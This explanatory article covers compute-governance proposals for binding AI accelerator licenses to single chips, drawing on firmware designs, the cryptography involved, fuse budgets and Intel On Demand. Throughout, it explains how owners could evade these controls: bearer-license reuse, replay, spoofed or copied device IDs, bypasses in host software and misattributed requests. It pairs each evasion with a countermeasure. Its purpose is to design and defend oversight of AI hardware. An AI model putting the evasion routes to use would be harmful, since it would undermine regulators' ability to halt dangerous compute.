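# Binding AI Compute Licenses to Individual Chips

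## What a compute license is and why it must name one chip

A compute license, also called an operating license or a compute-permission token, is a small digital file that permits an AI accelerator to do a set amount of computation. AI accelerators are the specialized chips that data centers use by the thousand to train and run large AI models. Under a licensing regime, each accelerator would store an allowance, the amount of computation it may still do, and subtract from it as it works. When the allowance reached zero, the chip would stop or slow drastically until its owner supplied a new license. A prepaid electricity meter works in much the same way. As of December 2026, there is no public sign that any accelerator in use enforces such a regime.

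The proposals come from compute governance, the part of AI policy that works through access to computing hardware. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, had two uses in mind. Stolen or smuggled accelerators would stop working once their last license ran out, and a regulator alarmed by a dangerous new AI capability could hold back licenses more widely. Both uses fail if a file issued for an approved chip also unlocks a stolen one. A license therefore needs a binding, some property that makes every chip except the intended one reject it. (A compute license is unrelated to an export license, the legal permit to ship chips abroad.)

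### Why proposals withhold renewals

A chip's owner decides what data reach it, so leaving all chips running and sending an "off" command to the few that should stop is unreliable, though it would seem simpler. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out that an owner could block any such command, and they conclude that refusing to renew a license is the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. Petrie (2025) adds in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that no command can reach a chip that is in an unknown place, physically shielded and cut off from the internet. His design works as a deadman's switch, like the pedal that a train driver has to keep pressed. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, and only fresh authorization raises it.

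Under this arrangement, an owner gains nothing by disconnecting a chip from the network, because the allowance still runs down. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) notes that the scheme would also work on air-gapped machines, which have no outside network connection, because a license can be delivered on a storage device.

The drawback is that a refusal takes effect only when the current allowance runs out. The sample license in Petrie's 2024 design permits 10^15 clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock), which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in a little under eight days. Any unused licenses the owner has saved would lengthen the delay. Smaller licenses shorten it, but then a broken connection to the authority idles lawful machines sooner, so Petrie recommends licenses that last for days.

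### Origins and maturity

Two American research organizations published the idea in January 2024. One was the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), whose report *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) proposed "operating licenses". Every high-performance data center AI chip would carry a hardened security module. The module would block the chip unless its firmware, the low-level software built into the device, was valid and up to date. Where the rules required a license, the chip would also need a current one from the manufacturer or a regulator. The report described this license as "chip-specific", so the proposal tied each license to a single device from the start.

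Kulp and colleagues at RAND called their version "offline licensing" and divided it into a license, a meter that counts work, and throttling that begins when the license is used up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty governance mechanisms, reports that their unlicensed chip would keep running at 1 percent of its computing performance. At that rate, an owner would need about a hundred unlicensed chips to match one licensed chip.

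In 2024, Petrie described a minimal version of compute licensing that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, drew on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers and matched each main way of abusing a license with a countermeasure. Petrie and colleagues proposed sealing each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with an auxiliary "guarantee processor". In their scheme, a license might cover only certain acts, such as a very large training run, and might need signatures from several governments. They also considered a baseline ruleset, a list of computations that a chip would always perform even without a license, to limit the power of whoever issues licenses. Petrie's 2025 design spreads the license check over thousands of small circuits on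 each chip.

Almost none of this has been built. Ansari rates both hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D", the second-lowest of four tiers, which he defines as technically plausible but without working prototypes. He also cites Barnett and colleagues, who found no functional prototypes for a related problem, metering computation on the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build adequate hardware security.

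The firmware route looked quicker. Petrie guessed in 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, with deployment possible within a year. In September 2025, Al Ramiah and colleagues still called the firmware version easy to implement, though they rated its resistance to tampering as low. These judgments are compatible with Ansari's, which concerns hardware rather than a software update that a well-equipped owner might defeat. But more than a year after Petrie's estimate, there is no public sign of such firmware on an AI chip.

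Authors in this field often cite Intel On Demand as a commercial precedent. The program sold licenses that unlock extra features on Intel's server processors, but it never covered AI accelerators. It may also be ending. 3DTested's *Intel quietly shelved the contentious "pay as you go" chip licensing program* relays a report that Intel archived the program's public code in November 2025. The evidence is thin, but it is reason enough not to describe On Demand as a current product.

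*WADJET* (2026), published in November, describes the closest thing to a working prototype. It places a gate in front of a small accelerator for matrix multiplication, the basic operation of neural networks. The gate lets the accelerator run only jobs sealed under a key that an authority supplies. The prototype uses a reconfigurable chip on a small development board rather than a data center processor, and it authorizes whole jobs, whereas a compute license would authorize an amount of work. Its security also depends on a program on the board that loads the key and locks it in place. There is still no public demonstration of a licensed AI accelerator.

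### One license from request to expiry

Licensing involves four parties: the authority, the chipmaker, the chip and the owner. The authority decides who gets licenses and authenticates them. It might be a regulator, a chipmaker or a group of states. Petrie would rather keep chipmakers out of that role, because a company that fears bad publicity has a reason not to refuse its customers, but he would let them distribute approved licenses from their existing servers. The chipmaker writes and signs the firmware, which contains the data the chip uses to recognize the authority, so everyone has to trust the chipmaker even if it has no say over licenses. The chip checks the licenses. The owner carries messages between the chip and the authority, and is the party most likely to cheat.

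In Petrie's firmware design a license goes through these steps:

1. The owner reads the chip's device ID, a number unique to that chip, and sends it to the authority with whatever the rules demand about the owner, the purpose and the location. An email would do.
2. The authority decides whether this owner may use this chip. If so, it writes a license that states the chip, a license number and an amount of computation, and signs it.
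3. The owner receives the file and loads it into the chip's memory.
4. The chip checks the signature, compares the device ID in the file with its own, and confirms that the license number is higher than any it has used before.
5. The chip permanently records the license number, adds the permitted amount to its allowance and starts work.
6. The chip subtracts each clock cycle from the allowance. At zero it halts and looks for another license, and if it finds none it reports an error and computes nothing.

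If the owner switches the machine off between the last two steps, the rest of the allowance is lost. Preserving it would require memory that the chip can rewrite but the owner cannot, and Petrie does not assume that existing chips have any to spare.

### The cryptographic tools

Four standard techniques do the work in these steps and in the variants of them.

A **digital signature** uses a pair of keys. The authority signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Suppose the authority signs the sentence "chip 41 may run 10^15 cycles". If the owner changes 41 to 42, the check fails, and the owner cannot produce a new signature without the private key. The chip stores only the public key, so it contains no secret that would help a forger.

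**Shared-key authentication** uses a single secret held by both the authority and the chip. The authority combines the secret with the message to compute a short tag, and chip 41 repeats the calculation and compares the results. The method needs only small circuits, and Petrie suggests adding it to some chips in case quantum computers one day break common signature schemes. But the secret used to check a tag can also be used to make one, so if all chips shared one secret, a leak from any of them would allow forged licenses for the whole fleet. If each chip has its own secret, a leak exposes only one device, and a tag made for chip 41 already fails on chip 42.

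A **nonce** is a number used once. The chip generates a random number, say 583920, and sends it with its request. The authority includes 583920 in the text it signs, and the chip accepts only a license that contains that number. Tomorrow the chip will generate a different number, and today's license will no longer match. Real nonces are far longer, so they practically never repeat.

A **monotonic counter** is a stored number that can only go up and keeps its value when the power goes off. A chip that has used license 12 stores 12, then accepts 13 and rejects 12 and 11. Chips already use such counters to block old firmware. Without that block, an owner could reinstall a version from before the licensing rules. Chipmakers can build the counters from microscopic fuses that the chip burns and nobody can restore. Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits,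 while weekly licenses over five years would take 260 if each one burned a fuse.

### What a signature leaves open

A signature establishes who issued a license and that nobody has altered it since, but it limits who may use the license only if the signed text does. For example, a license signed by the authority might read, in full, "the holder may run 10^15 cycles". Every accelerator that holds the authority's public key can verify the signature, but none can check whether the license was issued for it, because the text doesn't identify a chip. This is a bearer license, which works on any chip that receives it, as a banknote works for anyone who holds it. Unlike a banknote, it can be copied for free, so a buyer could use a single license on a warehouse full of chips without forging anything or breaking any cryptography.

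Engineers call the reuse of a valid message a replay, and this can happen with licenses in two ways. In same-device replay, an owner repeatedly loads one license on the chip the authority issued it for. This lets the owner keep running known, registered chips on old licenses after the authority refuses to renew them. In cross-device replay, an owner uses a license issued for one chip on another, so an approved machine can supply licenses for smuggled chips that should never have had one. Cross-device replay can also spread to more chips at little extra cost, and Petrie considers attacks that work on thousands of chips at low cost the most important to prevent.

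A defense against one kind of replay may do nothing about the other.

| What the chip checks | An old license on the same chip | A license issued for another chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature only | Accepts | Accepts |
| Signature and license counter | Rejects | Accepts if the license number exceeds its own counter |
| Signature and device ID | Accepts | Rejects |
| Signature, license counter and device ID | Rejects | Rejects |
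| Signature and the chip's own fresh nonce | Rejects | Rejects |

The counter stops a chip from reusing a license but doesn't stop other chips from using it. If chip 41 has used license 13, it will reject that license from now on, but chip 42 keeps its own counter, which may still stand at 5 and so would not block license 13. O'Gara and colleagues therefore list a rising license number as the defense against repeated use on one chip, and an unmodifiable device ID, named in the license, as the defense against use on several. Taken literally, their counter rule would let a chip reuse its last license, because it rejects only numbers lower than the last one used. Petrie's version avoids this by requiring a strictly higher number.

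A nonce handles both kinds of replay with one check, but the authority sees only a random number and cannot tell which chip produced it. An owner could submit a number from a smuggled chip under the name of an approved one and receive a license valid for the smuggled chip. The device ID has a different weakness, because the check in step 4 compares the license with whatever identity the chip currently reports. Petrie warns that if an owner can change that identity, a single license could again serve thousands of chips.

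## How a license issued for one chip can work on another

A chip accepts a license when every check it makes succeeds. A license can work on the wrong chip if that chip lacks a necessary check or can pass a check meant to exclude it. This happens when the license names no recipient, when an owner can change or copy the identity it names, when the check runs in software that the owner controls, when all chips share one secret key, or when two chips produce the same nonce. Misattributed requests are a separate problem because the owner deceives the authority, while every check on the chip works as intended.

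### No named recipient

A bearer license doesn't identify a particular chip, so a chip can't check whether the license was issued for it. Petrie's sample license of 10^15 clock cycles would last about 6.8 days on a chip running at 1.7 GHz (1.7 billion cycles a second). If it were a bearer license and an owner copied it to 10,000 chips, it would yield about 68,000 chip-days, or 186 years of work for a single chip, even though the authority had approved less than a week.

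License counters would limit the file to a total of 68,000 chip-days, since each chip would accept it only once. But an owner with one approved chip would receive a new license about every week and could use each one on the other 9,999 chips too. Without counters, the chips could reuse even the first file indefinitely.

Other details in a license may not bind it to a particular chip, even if they seem to. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a license could include an expiry date as well as the chip's identity. On its own, a date limits how long copies of the license work, but not how many chips can use them. O'Gara and colleagues describe license numbers that start at zero for each chip operator, so a number could tell one customer's licenses apart without showing which chip each is for.

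### The comparison with internet tokens

Internet engineers have dealt with a similar problem in OAuth 2.0, a framework that gives an application limited access to data on someone else's server. The application gets an access token from an authorization server and presents it to the server that holds the data. If the token is a bearer token, anyone with a copy can use it.

Two internet standards tie the token to a cryptographic key, so that a copied token is useless without the key. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705; Campbell, Bradley and colleagues) has the authorization server put a short fingerprint of the application's certificate into the token. The data server accepts the token only over a connection on which the application presents that certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof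 of Possession (DPoP)* (RFC 9449; Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) has the application sign a short statement for each request, containing the server's address, the time and a fingerprint of the token.

The comparison fails because the two kinds of holder want different things. Fett and colleagues mainly aim to stop outsiders from using leaked or stolen tokens. The rightful holder usually wants to protect the token, since they would be the victim of the theft. But an owner with one approved chip and a warehouse of smuggled ones would rather share the license among them. O'Gara and colleagues observe that much work on chip security has aimed to protect users, whereas governance mechanisms have to treat users as possible attackers.

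Fett and colleagues also consider a dishonest holder. A bank employee might sign statements in advance on an office computer and copy them to another machine that the bank's audit controls don't reach. Their remedy is to require each statement to include an unpredictable number from the server, so the employee can't sign it in advance. Even so, anyone who controls the application while it is online can produce new statements for use on another device. This is less of a risk when a compute license is used, because the chip that checks the license also does the work. But an owner can do much the same thing earlier, when requesting the license.

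Software licensing is a closer parallel, because sellers of software have long distrusted their customers. Misra (2000), in *Strategies to Combat Software Piracy*, expects that some customers will lend out programs for a small fee. He argues that nobody can prevent copying while machines are indistinguishable, since a program that runs on one will run on another. In his scheme, the customer gives the seller a machine ID and receives a signed license containing both the machine's ID and the program's. The machine opens the program only if both IDs match.

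Misra relies on three assumptions: that each machine has a unique ID nobody can change, that a secure kernel (the protected core of the operating system) checks the license, and that nobody can break the cryptography. A compute license that names its chip needs equivalents of all three.

### An identity that the owner can change or copy

A device ID does not have to be secret, since owners include it in their license requests. But each chip must be unable to report any ID except its own. Suppose the authority issues a license for chip 41, and the owner can make chip 42 report the number 41. Chip 42 will accept the license, because the IDs match and the signature on the unaltered file is still valid.

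A device identity key offers more protection, because a chip can prove that it holds the key without revealing it. However, two chips with the same key would have the same identity. O'Gara and colleagues raise this problem about checks on a chip's location. If an owner could read one chip's private key and load it onto another, the second chip could respond in place of the first. Licenses would have the same problem, because the authority would see one approved chip while every chip with that key could use its licenses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says it is unclear whether current chips could keep such a key safe from physical attack.

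An identity may also move without anyone copying it. Aura and Gollmann (1999), in *Software license management with smart cards*, described a way to bind software licenses to tamper-resistant cards and transfer them between cards. This suits a customer who has several cards but wants to carry only one. But if an accelerator's identity is stored in a removable part, someone could move that part to an unapproved accelerator, which would then take on the identity. O'Gara and colleagues mention component pairing as a defense, in which parts compare identifiers and do not work in a new combination.

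### A check in host software

An accelerator runs inside a server, called the host, which the owner controls. The host's main processor runs the operating system and the drivers that send jobs to the accelerator. If a driver checks the license and then starts the accelerator, the accelerator itself has verified nothing. Even if the license has a valid signature and names the right chip, an owner who can alter the driver can bypass the binding.

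Misra found a similar limit for programs that check their own licenses. Such a check can stop a customer who can only copy the file, but he saw no general defense against a determined opponent who can analyze and change the checking code.

Splitting the license check between the accelerator and the host can leave a less obvious gap. An accelerator might verify the signature in hardware but get its device ID from the driver. It would reject forged licenses but accept a genuine license for another chip if the driver supplied that chip's ID. Protected hardware therefore has to both hold the chip's ID and compare it with the one in the license.

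*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for this kind of independence too, but to protect AI models and data. It requires accelerators to prove their identity and configuration with hardware-protected keys, so that a remote party does not have to trust the host. The standard sets this requirement for secure facilities and does not show that current accelerators meet it.

Firmware is harder for an owner to replace than a driver, because an accelerator can refuse firmware its maker has not signed. But a signed version may contain a flaw, and Petrie warns that an owner could exploit it indefinitely on any chip that had not yet raised its minimum firmware version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges firmware-based licenses on current chips "very unlikely to be secure against state actors", although it suggests that security cameras or other ways of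 revealing tampering might help.

### One secret key for all chips

With shared-key authentication, if every chip holds the same secret and the license names no recipient, its tag is correct on every chip, so the license is again a bearer license. If the license names chip 41, chip 42 will reject it, and the remaining danger is a leak of the secret. Someone who extracted the secret from one compromised chip could make valid licenses for all the others, though this would strictly be forgery rather than replay.

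Giving several circuits the same secret can also expose it faster. In one of Petrie's 2025 designs, which uses no cryptography, the authority and a circuit on the chip hold the same 10,000 secret bits. The circuit's nonce selects 50 of those bits, and a valid license has to contain them, so each license reveals up to 50 bits to the owner. Petrie allows for about 100 licenses over five years, which could reveal half the secret. By then, he estimates, an attacker would need about a year to guess a license. If 100 circuits had the same secret, issuing one license for each could reveal half of it in the first month. Petrie recommends a unique secret for each circuit, so that reading one secret doesn't let an attacker unlock many circuits.

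He also suggests using separate authorization keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage if someone steals a key. As a side effect, a license for one batch would fail on every other batch. To work on only one chip within its batch, the license would still need something that identified that chip.

### Two chips with the same nonce

A license tied to a nonce works on any chip that is waiting for that number, so it is bound to one chip only if no other chip ever waits for the same number. Petrie estimates the risk for a million chips, each with 1,000 license-checking circuits that receive two licenses a day for five years. That is about 3.65 trillion licenses, although his paper gives a total ten times as large. With 128-bit random nonces, the chance that a new nonce would match any earlier license is about 1 in 10^26. The chance of any match among all 3.65 trillion is larger,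 at about 2 in 100 trillion, but still negligible.

Shorter nonces would not be safe at this scale. A 32-bit nonce has about 4.3 billion possible values, so on average each value would appear in about 850 of those licenses.

With long nonces, a faulty random number generator is a greater concern than coincidence. A chance match in Petrie's design would unlock one of a chip's many circuits, whereas a flaw in the generators could make many circuits repeat the same numbers, whatever their length. Petrie recommends combining several sources of randomness. Because a generator's integrity can be hard to verify, he also proposes circuits that build each nonce from a unique ID and a counter that advances with every license. Two such circuits can produce the same nonce only if they have the same ID, so this version again depends on an ID that nobody can change or copy.

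### Misattributed requests

Suppose chip 41 is approved and chip 42 is smuggled. Chip 42 generates the nonce 583920, and its owner sends it to the authority as if it came from chip 41. The authority finds chip 41 in good standing and signs a license that contains 583920. Chip 41 would reject this license because it never generated that nonce. Chip 42 accepts it, as designed, because the license is signed by the authority and contains the nonce chip 42 generated.

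A license counter or a fresh nonce does not help here, because nobody has reused a license. The license is correctly bound to chip 42, but the authority meant to approve chip 41. If the signed text also contained chip 41's device ID, chip 42 would reject the license, provided its own identity was secure. Without that ID, the authority needs proof of which chip generated the nonce before it signs. Petrie's 2025 paper leaves open how the authority decides what to approve, so its nonce check does not settle whether the license went to the intended chip.

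The internet standards leave a similar gap. Fett and colleagues stress that their method does not identify the application. The application chooses its own keys, and the authorization server ties the token to whichever key the application proves it holds. If the application also identifies itself another way, nothing cryptographically links the two proofs, so one could have come from another source. Campbell and colleagues likewise let a server tie a token to a certificate the application made itself, without checking who the application is.

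Misattributed requests are harder to scale up than bearer licenses, because one bearer license could run 10,000 smuggled chips, while misattribution would take a separate license for each chip. If the authority also kept count and allowed each approved chip only one license at a time, every license diverted to a smuggled chip would leave an approved chip without one.

The table sets out all six cases and the binding that stops each one.

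| Case | What reaches the wrong chip | Why the chip accepts it | What stops it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No recipient named | A genuine license with no chip identity | It has nothing to compare with its own identity | A device ID or the chip's own nonce in the signed text |
| Identity changed or copied | A genuine license for an identity that the chip now reports as its own | The identities match | An unchangeable device ID, or a device identity key that cannot leave the chip |
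| Check in host software | A command to start, or a device ID supplied by the host | It relies on the host's answer | A device ID or nonce that the chip itself checks in protected hardware |
| One secret key for all chips | A license with a tag made from the shared secret | The tag is correct on every chip | A different secret for each chip, or a digital signature that covers a device ID or nonce |
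| Same nonce on two chips | A genuine license with the number that the chip is waiting for | The numbers match | Long, unpredictable nonces, with a device ID as a second check |
| Misattributed request | A genuine license for the chip's own nonce | Every check succeeds as intended | Proof of which chip generated the nonce, checked against the authority's records before it signs |

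## Writing a chip's identity into the signed license

Petrie's 2024 firmware design binds a license in the plainest way. The file states which chip it is for, and the authority signs that statement together with everything else in the file. A license has three fields and a signature. License 13 for chip 41, with a shortened device ID, would contain:

```
cycles_allowed:  1000000000000000
device_id:       41
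license_id:      13
signature:       (computed from the three fields above)
```

The license ID is the increasing license number described earlier. Nothing in the file is secret. The owner can read, email and copy it, because the protection comes from the checks that each chip makes.

### The checks, the record and the countdown

The chip runs this routine when it powers on and again whenever its allowance runs out:

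```
allowance = 0                        # at power-on
last_id   = number in permanent memory

L = license the owner has loaded
if L is missing:                                     halt
if L.signature does not match the three fields:      halt
if L.device_id is not this chip's own ID:            halt
if L.license_id is not higher than last_id:          halt

record L.license_id in permanent memory
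allowance = L.cycles_allowed
run, subtracting 1 per clock cycle, until allowance = 0
```

The chip records the license before it adds the cycles. If it added the cycles first and then failed to record the license, it could use the same license again. Counters made of fuses are vulnerable to this failure. Petrie notes in his 2025 paper that writing to such memory takes a high-voltage supply from outside the protected circuit, which an attacker might disable. A careful design would therefore read the counter back after writing to it and add the cycles only if the count had changed. Recording first does mean that a power failure between the two steps wastes a license.

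The countdown needs as much protection as the checks, because an owner who could reset it would make one license permanent without replaying anything. Ansari reports that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI accelerator, already has counters for arithmetic operations and data transfers, and that a license could set their maximum values. He considers this the cheapest way to meter computation but the weakest against a determined owner, because firmware interfaces give access to the counters and Nvidia designed them for debugging.

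### What each ID does

The device ID prevents other chips from using a license. Because it never changes, only the license ID, which increases with each new license, can stop the licensed chip from using the same file twice.

The license ID could not replace the device ID, even if the authority never gave two licenses the same number. Suppose the authority numbers all licenses in one worldwide series and issues number 7,000,013 to chip 41. If chip 42 last used number 7,000,002, it will accept chip 41's license because the number is higher. Chip 42 stores only its own license history, and a scheme that works offline gives it no way to check chip 41's.

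With both checks, each license works once and on one chip, as long as the chip reports its ID correctly. Because the number must rise, the owner also has to load licenses in increasing order. An owner with licenses 13, 14 and 15 can use them one after another, but loading 15 first makes 13 and 14 unusable.

### One signature for all three fields

If the device ID were outside the signed text, for instance in the file's name, an owner could change it from 41 to 42 and the signature would still match. If the license ID were outside, the owner could use the license, raise the ID from 13 to 14, and load the license again. If the number of cycles were outside, the owner could add zeros to it.

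A single signature over all the fields prevents an owner from combining parts of different licenses. Suppose the authority instead signed one statement naming the chip and another granting 10^15 cycles under license number 13. An owner could take the statement naming chip 42 from an old license, combine it with the new grant meant for chip 41, and present chip 42 with two genuine signatures.

The format also has to make clear where one field ends and the next begins. If the authority signed the digits of the device ID followed directly by those of the license ID, chip 41's license 13 and chip 4's license 113 would both be written as 4113. If their cycle counts were also equal, one signature would be valid for both licenses. Fixed-length fields prevent this.

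### What the firmware needs from the chip

All these checks are code, so the chip must verify that it is running the right code. Petrie's 2024 design relies on three security features that he describes as relatively common.

Firmware verification makes the chip refuse any firmware its maker has not signed. Without it, an owner could install firmware that skips the license checks, or replace the authority's public key with their own and sign licenses for themselves. Petrie's 2025 design protects the key more strongly by building it into the circuit itself, which also reduces the risk that someone configures the wrong key after manufacture.

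Another is the block on older firmware described earlier. The update that introduces licensing has to raise the minimum version the chip will run, because earlier versions don't check licenses.

To record which licenses the chip has used, the design also needs memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner cannot rewrite. If the chip kept a list in ordinary flash memory, the kind that stores files on a phone, an owner could copy the memory when the list ends at license 12, use license 13, and then restore the copy. The chip would then accept license 13 a second time. Encrypting or signing the list would not help, because the old copy was genuine when the owner made it. Storing a single number instead of a list has the same flaw if the owner can restore an earlier value.

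Fuses don't have this flaw because burning one physically changes the chip. Once a chip has burned its thirteenth fuse, its count can't drop back below thirteen, even if the owner restores or replaces every file around it.

Petrie concluded from public documentation that the H100 appears to have all three features. He accepts that physical attacks could still defeat a firmware-only design, but expects them to require expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. He suggests unannounced inspections to check for tampering and confirm the chips' locations. He also proposes a bug bounty, a reward for researchers who find flaws and report them privately. A software flaw could be worse than a physical attack, since one flaw in the device check could affect every chip that runs the same firmware.

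### A budget of fuses

A chip can record a count by burning one fuse for each license. Binary would fit much larger numbers into the same space, but going from 1 to 2 in binary changes 01 to 10, which means resetting a bit to zero, and a burned fuse can't be reset.

Each license therefore uses up one of the chip's spare bits. To last five years (1,826 days), a chip with 100 spare bits, which is within the range Petrie guessed, would need licenses of about 18 days each, even if it ran without interruption. The table repeats this calculation for other numbers of spare bits and lists the corresponding clock cycles for a chip running at 1.7 GHz.

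| Spare fuse bits | Length of each license over five years | Cycles per license |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 36.5 days | 5.4 × 10^15 |
| 100 | 18.3 days | 2.7 × 10^15 |
| 260 | 7 days | 1.0 × 10^15 |
| 2,000 | 22 hours | 1.3 × 10^14 |

The last row matches a design from Petrie's 2025 paper, in which each license-checking circuit has about 2,000 antifuses, enough for daily licenses over five years. (Writing to an antifuse creates a connection, instead of breaking one as in a fuse.) A chip with 10,000 such circuits would need 20 million antifuses. The shortage of bits is thus a limit of existing chips, which their makers did not design for licensing, and new chips could avoid it by adding some circuitry.

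Restarts use up the fuses faster, because each one erases the remaining allowance and the chip must burn another fuse for a new license. If the chip with 100 spare bits restarted every 30 days, it would use one full 18-day license and part of a second in each period, and its fuses would run out after a little over four years. Gaps in the numbering would also use up fuses, since a chip that accepted license 17 after license 12 would have to burn five to record it.

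Once the last fuse has been used, the chip can no longer distinguish a new license from an old one. A secure design would then have to reject all further licenses, ending the chip's useful life.

Longer licenses use fewer fuses but weaken the authority's control. With 18-day licenses, a decision to stop a chip could take up to 18 days to have an effect, or about nine on average if made at a random time, not counting any licenses the owner had saved.

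The authority can vary the length of its licenses. If it issued 30-day licenses for four years, it would use 49 of the 100 fuses, and the remaining 51 would allow weekly licenses in the fifth year. It could also switch to shorter licenses earlier if the risks grew, but it could not shorten a license it had already given to an owner.

Burning a fuse for only every tenth license would make the fuses last longer, but the chip would have to track the licenses in between in rewritable memory. An owner who could restore that memory to an earlier state could reuse those licenses indefinitely and never reach the one that burns the next fuse.

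### Naming a chip by its key

Instead of a device ID, a license can name its recipient through a key that only one chip holds.

One variant is shared-key authentication with a different secret for each chip. The chipmaker writes the secret into the chip and gives the authority a copy. A tag made with chip 41's secret fails verification on chip 42, so the license needs no device ID. The license still needs the license ID, or a fresh number from the chip, to stop chip 41 from using it twice. The tag doesn't hide the license's contents.

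Petrie proposes 256-bit secrets for some of the circuits in his 2025 design. For a million chips with one secret each, the authority's list would take up only 32 megabytes, or 32 gigabytes if each chip had 1,000 circuits with a secret for each. The size is manageable, but the entire list has to stay secret, because anyone who copied it could write licenses for the whole fleet. The authority could avoid keeping a list by calculating each chip's secret from its device ID and one master secret, a standard technique called key derivation, but anyone who stole the master secret could then calculate the secrets of every chip.

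Signed licenses have a similar weak point, since a thief with the authority's private key could also forge licenses for every chip. But an outside auditor could check signed licenses with only the public key. To check licenses based on shared secrets, the auditor would need the secrets themselves and could then issue licenses too. That would be awkward for a group of states that wanted to check one another's licenses. The chipmaker could also forge licenses of this kind if it kept the secrets it wrote into the chips.

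An authority that signs licenses must also avoid losing its private key, because without it nobody could renew a license and every chip would eventually stop. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several locations and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the key.

The authority can also specify the recipient by encrypting the license. Each chip has a pair of keys, and a license encrypted with chip 41's public key can be opened only with chip 41's private key. This hides the terms from everyone who handles the file, including the chip's owner. Secrecy adds little when the license contains only a number of cycles, but it could matter if the license also listed permitted uses or details about a customer.

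Encryption does not show who wrote a message, however. Anyone who knew chip 41's public key could encrypt an invented license to it, so the authority must also sign the text, which should still name chip 41. Suppose the text read only "license 13, 10^15 cycles" and a firmware flaw leaked the decrypted text from the chip. The owner could encrypt that text again with chip 42's public key, and chip 42 would find a genuine signature inside. If the signed text named chip 41, chip 42 would reject it.

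For this variant, the authority needs its own signing key and a list of the chips' public keys. The list can be public, but it must be correct. If an owner got a smuggled chip's key listed under chip 41's name, the authority would encrypt chip 41's licenses with the smuggled chip's key. Whether the smuggled chip could use them would again depend on the device ID in the signed text.

| | Signature over a device ID | Tag made with the chip's own secret | Signed license encrypted to the chip |
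| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protects against changes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the signature |
| Hides the terms | No | No | Yes |
| What the chip holds | Its ID and the authority's public key | A secret of its own | Its private key, its ID and the authority's public key |
| What the authority must keep secret | One private key | Every chip's secret, or one master secret | One private key |
| What it must record for each chip | Device ID and last license number | Device ID and last license number | Device ID, public key and last license number |

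The signature over a device ID has the clearest advantage in a regime with several authorities or outside auditors, because it requires no secret on the chip and lets anyone check a license. The other two variants depend on the chip protecting its secret.

### Intel On Demand

Each license in Intel's On Demand program named a single processor and could switch on features such as built-in circuits for compression and encryption. Intel offered the program on the 4th and 5th generations of its Xeon server processors, as either a one-time activation or a pay-per-use plan.

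The archived code is one of several signs that the program is over. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* and a TechSpot report, which both rely on the technology site Phoronix, say that Intel removed much of the related material from its website. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that the newer "Granite Rapids" processors lack the feature.

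The binding uses the Protected Processor Inventory Number (PPIN), a 64-bit number that identifies an individual processor. According to Lenovo's guide for server owners, *Enable Intel® On Demand*, the buyer reads the PPIN from the processor and enters it on a Lenovo website, along with the machine's type and serial number and a code from the purchase. The website generates an activation key for that processor. The buyer loads the key and restarts the server.

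The license resembles Petrie's. Intel (2022) documents a format with fixed-length fields for the license type, a 64-bit license ID, the PPIN and the features to activate. The signature also covers reserved space that the firmware ignores. *Intel Software Defined Silicon* (Box, 2022), by the engineer who submitted the driver to Linux, describes the license as a token that the processor authenticates with a key written earlier to its internal memory.

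A key with the wrong PPIN fails. Lenovo's *Enable Intel® On Demand Troubleshooting* lists the error message "Invalid processor PPIN in Activation key". The published format does not establish whether the processor itself checks the PPIN or leaves this to the server's management software. This difference would be crucial for a compute license, because the owner may control that software.

A replacement processor needs a new key. The owner enters the PPINs of the old and new processors on Lenovo's website, which issues a key for the new one. *tools/arch/x86* (Box, 2022), a change to the Linux tool that reads these licenses, includes a field for the previous PPIN, so a license can record the move. Lenovo's instructions include no step for turning off the features in the old processor. That is reasonable if the old processor is broken, but an authority issuing compute licenses would also have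 to make sure that the old chip had stopped running.

On Demand also has to work with limited memory. Intel's processors signal when they have used 50, 75 and 90 percent of the updates their license memory permits, and they limit the number of activations between restarts. Their count of licenses can only go up. Lenovo tells customers with several keys to install them in the order they received them. Its guide gives no reason, so it isn't clear whether the order defends against replay.

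The main difference from a compute license is that a one-time activation is permanent. Loading the key again gains the customer nothing, and Intel cannot end the activation by refusing to renew it. A processor with no license still has its basic functions.

The pay-per-use plan comes closer, since the processor measures how much the customer uses each feature. In the format Intel documents, the processor counts use in one-second units by default and reports the totals in a certificate that contains its PPIN. The totals can be used for billing, but unlike Petrie's design, with its allowance, the format has no limit at which a feature would stop.

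## Tying a license to a random number the chip generates

A chip does not need a permanent record of used licenses if it accepts only a license issued for its latest request. Petrie proposed this in his 2024 firmware design as a fallback for chips whose owners could rewrite the stored record. Such a chip would generate a request containing random data whenever it powered on. The owner would forward it to the authority, and the signed reply would let the chip perform a set number of operations before it had to generate another request.

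Petrie's 2025 design turns this fallback into the main mechanism. A random number, the nonce, replaces both the device ID and the license number in the signed text. The design also moves the license check out of firmware, where a single flaw could defeat it, and into thousands of small circuits on each chip, which Petrie calls security blocks.

### From power-on to the first license

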